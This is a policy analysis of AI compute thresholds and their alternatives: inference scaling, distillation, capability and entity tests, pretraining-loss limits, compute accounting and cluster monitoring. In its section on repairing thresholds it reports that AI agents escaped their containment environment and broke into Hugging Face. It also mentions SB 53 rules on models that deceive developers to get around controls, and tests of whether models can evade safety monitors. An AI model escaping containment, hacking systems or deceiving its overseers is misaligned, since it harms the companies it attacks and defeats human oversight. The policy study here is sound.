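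Training compute thresholds do not count inference compute, the operations a finished model uses when it answers. A user can use more of it by letting the model reason for longer, generating many answers and keeping the best, or giving the model long documents to consult. Hooker cites an estimate that such techniques bring gains of 5 to 20 times. She is also concerned that a user could supply sensitive biological data to a model that was not trained on such data. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing threshold regimes and finds none that imposes a duty tied to inference. As an illustration rather than a measurement, it suggests that a capability needing 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers directly might need only 10^24 in one that samples repeatedly and reasons at length.

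Every task requires its own inference compute, so a group with few chips can apply it to only a few problems. This limits large-scale automated fraud more than it limits someone who needs one good answer about a pathogen.

Heavy inference also makes testing harder. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, observes that some recent models keep improving when they get far more compute per task than they had in training. An evaluator with a modest budget could therefore judge a model safe even though it becomes dangerous when someone spends more on running it. Heavy inference thus weakens both compute thresholds and their main alternative, capability tests.

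Distillation passes on abilities that came from a stronger model's compute, and European rules do not count that compute. Hooker cites the work on Aya 23, one of her examples of a small model beating a large one, as a case of distillation from a larger teacher. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) identifies another gap in the thresholds: fine-tuning an existing model, which takes very little compute. Both methods need a strong model to start from, which fits the claim by defenders of thresholds that new abilities appear first in large models. However, the same methods may bring those abilities to models below the threshold soon afterwards.

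### Predicting abilities from scale

A regulator who sets a threshold is guessing the scale at which dangerous abilities appear. Hooker argues that researchers have been bad at such predictions. Performance on particular tasks only sometimes follows scaling laws. Code generation has improved predictably over ten orders of magnitude of compute, while other abilities have improved erratically. Many of the reported laws are based on fewer than 100 data points, because each point requires training a model, which is expensive. Policy also needs forecasts several orders of magnitude ahead, where they are least reliable.

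Recent data suggest that even the link between loss and general capability can shift. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examined 13 OpenAI models that the company had tested on its own code. Their loss on this code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. General capability scores did not speed up to match, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), and researchers disagree about why.

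If nobody can predict what the next very large model will be able to do, that is a good reason to test it, and regulators can select the largest models for testing without forecasting any particular ability. Hooker's argument therefore does not rule out using compute as a first filter. It does count against any claim that danger begins at a known number of operations, and a regulator needs some such belief to prefer a threshold of 10^26 operations to one of 10^25.

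### Problems of counting

Hooker grants that operations have advantages as a unit, since the count does not depend on which chips a developer uses. But she objects that the laws of 2023 and 2024 did not explain how to count them, so developers could choose a convenient method. Models pass through several stages of training, sometimes at different companies. Some techniques, such as removing connections inside a model, lower the theoretical count without making the model much worse.

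The Commission's 2025 guidelines answered many of these questions for Europe. Mixture-of-experts models, which Hooker thought the rules did not clearly cover, are easy to account for if a developer counts the operations it performed. Different tokens go to different experts, so the total includes the training of all of them. Numerical precision is less settled. Hooker objected that the US order treated integer and floating-point operations alike, although low-precision arithmetic can produce a weaker model. The Commission also counts all operations equally.

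Better drafting cannot solve every problem on her list. Many products combine several models, or let models use tools and work with one another. These combinations can do things that none of their parts could, which a threshold for single models misses. Different kinds of model also need very different amounts of compute. A model that serves many languages needs more than a comparable model for one language, so a uniform threshold burdens its developer for reasons unrelated to risk.

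Field-specific thresholds have their own problems. The protein model xTrimoPGLM exceeded the US order's lower threshold for biological models by a factor of six without seeming much riskier than its predecessors. A developer could also have avoided that threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of its training data. Galactica, a 120-billion-parameter model, can work with such sequences but probably would not have counted as a biological model.

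### Thresholds without a stated risk, and Hooker's remedies

Hooker writes that no government has explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 rather than another number. In 2024 no model in use exceeded the American threshold, so the rule was a precaution against future models. Some harms that grow with scale, such as toxic text and leaks of private data from the training set, were already present in far smaller models. She wants governments to name the risks they have in mind, so that researchers can check whether the threshold addresses them.

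The executive order named some dangers, since it asked companies for test results on biological weapons and software flaws, but it gave no reason to think that these dangers start at 10^26 operations. This matters less for harmless models above the threshold if compute is only a first filter, because later checks can clear them. Dangerous models below the threshold would still be missed.

Hooker also points out that a model's compute count is the same with or without safety training. Defenders of compute thresholds would rely on later tests to detect that difference.

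Hooker's first remedy is a threshold that adjusts as the field changes. Fixed limits suit quantities whose distribution hardly changes, such as birth weight, which hospitals use to decide which babies need extra care, but AI models change every year. Governments already adjust other limits automatically. The European Union, for example, counts people as at risk of poverty if their income is below 60 percent of the median. Hooker would similarly examine the top 5 to 10 percent of each year's models, comparing them only with models of the same type, so that biological models are ranked separately from others.

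The second remedy is to rank the models by an index of several measures, including general performance, tests for the specific risks that worry the government, and possibly compute. The mix could change over time. Hooker also proposes standardising how developers count FLOP.

A percentile would keep the number of examinations manageable and would cover models already in use. But it would select the top tenth every year, whether none of the models were dangerous or half of them were. A developer would not know before training whether its model would fall in that group, because that depends on what its rivals release. Benchmark results are also unavailable until there is a model to test. Hooker's remedies would therefore rank models more closely by risk, but regulators would lose much of the early notice that makes compute attractive to them.

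### Frontier models below 10^26

The strongest challenge to the defenders' main factual claim, that the threshold would at least catch the leading models, came on 4 December 2026. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's pretraining losses since its early models. Radar Digital reports that Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 FLOP. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, added that many had used considerably less and that outsiders tend to overestimate the company's training compute. According to a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic confirmed that the 10^26 figure includes post-training.

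In a reply to that post, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, exceeded 10^26 FLOP. Nesov also estimates that matching the first version of Fable would still take about 10^26 FLOP with the better methods of late 2026. If so, the threshold still covers the strongest Claude models, though by a small margin.

Kaplan expects the problem to grow. As 机器之心 reports, he thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP in a training run, even if it didn't limit its own pace. Under California's law, such a company would not be a frontier developer, however capable its models. Many of its models could still exceed the European threshold. Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers. By Ho and colleagues' central estimate, this tenfold cut offsets about 15 months of algorithmic progress.

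The disclosure also casts doubt on outside counts of regulated models. Kumar and Manning based their forecast on a database of compute estimates. If those estimates are too high for one of the leading companies, fewer models may exceed 10^26 than they expected.

None of this makes compute unimportant to AI research. Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which

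software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If a company doubles its research compute and keeps its labour the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.45, or about 1.37. With ten times the compute, the factor is about 2.8. The research organisation METR attributed 80 percent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI itself. Tadepalli argues that accounting for growth in research compute brings the share below half, and he thinks this favours rules that restrict research compute.

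Thresholds on single models capture little of the compute used for experiments. A company can run 100 experiments of 10^24 FLOP each, 10^26 in all, without any coming near either threshold, and the Commission leaves out failed experiments even when it adds up the compute behind a finished model. Companies may supply some of the missing information. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publicly report three things, including how they divide their compute among their activities.

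## What could repair or replace compute thresholds?

In 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California decided the incident did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, the state's frontier AI law.

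That threshold could mean the 10^26 operations that make a model a frontier model, or the amount of harm that makes an event reportable. The harm definition is enough to explain the decision. Under SB 53, a developer that loses control of a frontier model must report it if someone dies or is injured. The developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in that injures nobody can fall outside both provisions, regardless of how much compute was used to train the model. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Newsom should have signed his earlier bill, SB 1047. That bill also used 10^26 operations, so his complaint can hardly be about the compute figure.

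California published a review of its AI rules, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's summary, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the review recommends wider incident reporting, baseline standards for all AI companies, and independent testing during training, development and deployment. It also recommends letting the state order the shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

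These recommendations are not yet law, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). If the legislature takes "all AI companies" literally, the baseline standards will apply to companies on both sides of the 10^26 line. But few people would want a five-person start-up to pay for the same tests as OpenAI, so the state would still need a way to decide which companies get the heavier duties. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, lists the choice of companies among the decisions California faces in implementing SB 53.

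### A lower compute threshold

The smallest change would be to keep counting operations but lower the threshold. Anthropic's proposal would lower it to 10^25 FLOP for large developers, and the best argument for this is the company's own disclosure about its training compute.

David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objects that a threshold of 10^25 would burden start-ups. He puts the leading models near 10^27, a hundred times higher. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than a tenth of his figure, though it may be right for the largest models of other companies. If so, training compute varies so much among leading developers that a threshold low enough to cover all of them will also cover many models well behind the frontier.

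A well-funded start-up can afford a 10^25 FLOP training run, so the burden on start-ups depends on what else the law requires. If "large" meant over $500 million in annual revenue, as it does in California, most start-ups could cross 10^25 without taking on the heavier duties. Anthropic has still had trouble winning people over. Gold (2026) reports in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that the backlash put the company on the defensive after a draft of its AI bill leaked in October.

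A lower threshold also goes out of date as quickly as a higher one. Suppose a legislature wanted the threshold to follow a fixed level of capability. By Ho and colleagues' central estimate, it would have to divide the number by six every year, and after three years it would reach

10^26 / 6^3 ≈ 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP

That is only about one and a half times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. At Heim and Koessler's prices, such a run would cost about $320,000, so the rule would cover university groups and small companies. Much of the appeal of a compute threshold was that it exempted them. Under Hooker's proposal to examine the top few percent of each year's models, by contrast, the cut-off rises as the frontier advances, so a capability that was worrying one year can go unexamined a few years later.

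### Regulating the company

An entity-based threshold applies to a developer based on its size or spending, and the resulting duties cover all its relevant work. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this approach in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment.

The main advantage of regulating companies instead of individual models is that a company cannot escape by training more efficiently or by splitting its compute among many smaller runs. If Anthropic stays at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in any training run, a test based on revenue or research spending will still cover it. Several of the practices that regulators care about, such as how a company guards its model weights and how closely it watches the agents that work on its own systems, also concern the company more than any one model.

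A measure proposed for the California ballot, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, shows what such a test might look like. It lists six measures of scale:

- a market valuation above $10 billion, with AI a substantial part of the business;
- more than $1 billion raised for AI development;
- more than $500 million a year spent on AI research and development;
- more than $500 million a year in revenue from AI products or services;
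- training with more than 10^26 operations, or another figure set by a new commission;
- more than 500 employees working on AI.

Besides meeting the proposal's scale requirement, a company would need to control AI systems above a capability threshold that the commission would define, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which advises the state's legislature.

The main objection to entity-based thresholds is that size is an even cruder proxy for danger than compute. A large firm can spend $500 million a year on AI that recommends films, while a small one can fine-tune a powerful open model for hacking. A revenue test would miss a thief who steals a model's weights, as well as a rich laboratory that sells nothing. A company could avoid a spending test by not classifying its work as AI research.

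Financial thresholds are also easy to bargain over. According to a 2025 California Assembly analysis, legislators narrowed SB 53 to address opponents' concerns, partly by raising the revenue figure for large developers. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Just over a year later, the state's review recommended mandatory independent testing.

### Capability thresholds

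A capability threshold tracks risk more closely than a compute threshold does, but it is circular. A developer cannot tell whether the rule applies to a model until someone tests it, but no one is required to test the model unless a rule already applies.

A capability threshold doesn't remove the need for some other threshold. Legislators can use compute as a first filter, as the EU Act does, or the developer's scale, as the California ballot proposal would.

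Testing models' capabilities is also getting harder. METR, which evaluates models for dangerous capabilities, found that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). A duty to test before release would also come too late for a model already in use inside the company that built it. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's recent charts include three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, and that the November model scores well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model.

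Outside evaluators can see such models only if the developer lets them. METR had extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic could redact anything not already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations that readers could not weigh for themselves.

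California is trying to build up a supply of testers. Newsom recently signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors and standards for their independence. A capability threshold would be hard to enforce without testers, though neither law solves the measurement problem.

### A limit on pretraining loss

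On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure that lies between compute and capability. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare models by perplexity, which is pretraining loss in another form. With natural logarithms,

perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

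Under the proposal, developers would agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not train past a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specified milestone, such as a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when the loss of OpenAI's models reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. OpenAI's o3 had a loss of 0.902. Falling from there to 0.70 would take about nine years at the pace that Cotra and Denain found for 2022 to 2025, but less than 16 months at the pace since early 2026.

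Unlike a compute threshold, a limit on loss accounts for better algorithms and data. A developer that halves the compute needed to reach a given loss can train a stronger model without crossing a compute threshold, but this wouldn't help it stay within a loss limit. A METR employee quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) therefore thinks perplexity is a much better basis for a limit than compute alone. Developers can also measure loss during pretraining and forecast it from smaller runs, so a loss limit would give them some of the early notice that a capability test cannot.

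OpenAI's data also only partly support an older criticism of the laws. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that the laws relied on larger pretraining runs continuing to produce better models, just as that approach might be "hitting a wall". This was a fair description of OpenAI in 2025. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-5.2 had barely better pretraining than GPT-4, a model almost three years older. But pretraining began to improve quickly with GPT-5.3, so regulators cannot safely ignore either pretraining or what follows it.

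Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He welcomed the exchange of data but argued that a limit on loss would miss the gains from reinforcement learning. He pointed to Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, whose capability scores rose while their loss barely changed. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. A low loss implies that a model is at least fairly capable, but a capable model can also have a higher loss.

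A limit could also change how developers train models. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) reports Kaplan's concern that developers would pretrain smaller models and rely more on reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. Lorica notes that developers could also spend the pause finding better training methods, and would then move faster once the limit was lifted.

Loss per token is hard to compare across companies because they divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a text equally well, with a loss of 1.2 per word. If one model's tokenizer splits each word into 1.25 tokens on average and the other's into 1.6, their losses per token are 0.96 and 0.75. OpenAI researchers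 answered that the adjustment is easy. This is true for tokenization, since evaluators can measure loss per character instead, but they would still need a common test text that no developer had trained on.

In a comment on the same post, Zach Stein-Perlman adds that a developer could probably make its loss look worse without much harm to the abilities it cares about, and that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming would be safe. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is harder to game than most alternatives, but agrees that a limit on pretraining alone is not enough.

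According to Faisal, Kaplan would replace the single limit with three measures: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors working inside the companies would check the results. This is a fuller capability threshold, and it has the same weakness. The measures are more relevant to danger than loss is, but they are harder to take and easier to dispute. Loss seems less useful as the only limit than as one of several signals, particularly as an early warning that a new model will be much stronger than the last.

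### Accounting for a company's compute

All the measures so far take a model or a company as the thing to classify. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would limit how a company uses its chips. Their scheme has four steps:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with details such as the chip type, the chip-hours used and the person or program responsible.
2. It converts the chip-hours to a common unit and sorts the jobs into capabilities work, which makes AI more capable, and everything else.
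3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of a random sample of the projects it has classed as non-capabilities work.
4. An outside auditor checks the figures.

Regulators or the companies could then limit how much compute goes to capabilities work. In Dean and Larsen's example, that work falls from 66 percent of all compute to 20 percent, while 51 percent goes to serving customers. The limit would cover experiments as well as finished models, and a company could not avoid it by making each training run smaller.

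The model of research progress that Tadepalli uses gives a rough idea of the effect. If total compute and research labour stay the same, cutting the share from 66 to 20 percent multiplies the rate of software progress by

(20/66)^0.45 ≈ 0.58

A ceiling on compute for capabilities work would slow progress by about 42 percent. The effect could be larger, because the ceiling would also restrict the AI agents that now do much of the research. But the slowdown would not last if the ceiling were only a fixed percentage of a company's compute. Kumar and Manning used a forecast in which compute for all AI work grows 3.4-fold a year. A company growing at that rate would have as much compute for capabilities work after one year as it had before the cut. A lasting slowdown would need a ceiling on the absolute amount, or a percentage that keeps falling.

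The main objection is that much of the work is hard to classify. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, accept that the boundary is too fuzzy for a perfect measure. For example, a study of how models deceive their users may also make the product more useful. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities work than let a company relabel its main research, and they would largely ignore activities that use little compute. But good ideas do not always need much compute, so some progress would continue under any ceiling.

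Companies would also have a strong motive to evade the accounting. Dean and Larsen think their basic scheme is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but they think stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to evade it. They suggest first including the disclosures in the safety frameworks that California already requires, then moving them to documents that carry real liability, such as financial reports. Anthropic has already published a snapshot of how it divides its compute and plans to let several outside organisations verify such figures from inside the company. Nobody has yet tested the accounting on a company that was trying to defeat it.

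### Monitoring clusters when training needs less compute

The original case for compute governance, which Sastry and colleagues set out, relied on large training runs being hard to hide. The table shows the hardware needed to complete a run in 90 days on H100 chips at 40 percent of peak speed, using Sastry and colleagues' figures for power use.

| Training compute | H100 chips | Power before cooling |
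|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | about 32,500 | 41 megawatts |
| 10^25 FLOP | about 3,250 | 4 megawatts |
| 10^24 FLOP | about 325 | 0.4 megawatts |

A 41-megawatt site needs a large building and a large grid connection, while a few hundred chips fit in an ordinary server room. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls by one row of this table about every 15 months. Newer chips shrink the required cluster further.

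This is a serious problem for any international agreement that relies on monitoring large clusters. If such an agreement banned models above a certain capability, inspectors who watched only the largest data centres could enforce it for a few years at most. They could lower the size at which a cluster must be declared, but each reduction would cover more sites, including more ordinary businesses, and make a hidden cluster easier to miss.

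An agreement to slow the leading developers is more promising, because their data centres should remain large and visible even if each training run becomes small. Discovering new methods still takes far more compute than copying them, and serving customers also takes many chips.

Knowing where the chips are would no longer be enough, because the same data centre can serve customers and run experiments. Governments would need to know what the chips were being used for, and rival governments would have to let each other's inspectors check. Dean and Larsen's logs are a possible starting point, but they contain the commercial secrets that Anthropic was unwilling to let METR publish, and states are likely to guard them even more closely. A rival outside the agreement could also undermine even a well-enforced slowdown by stealing the leaders' methods and using them on unmonitored chips.
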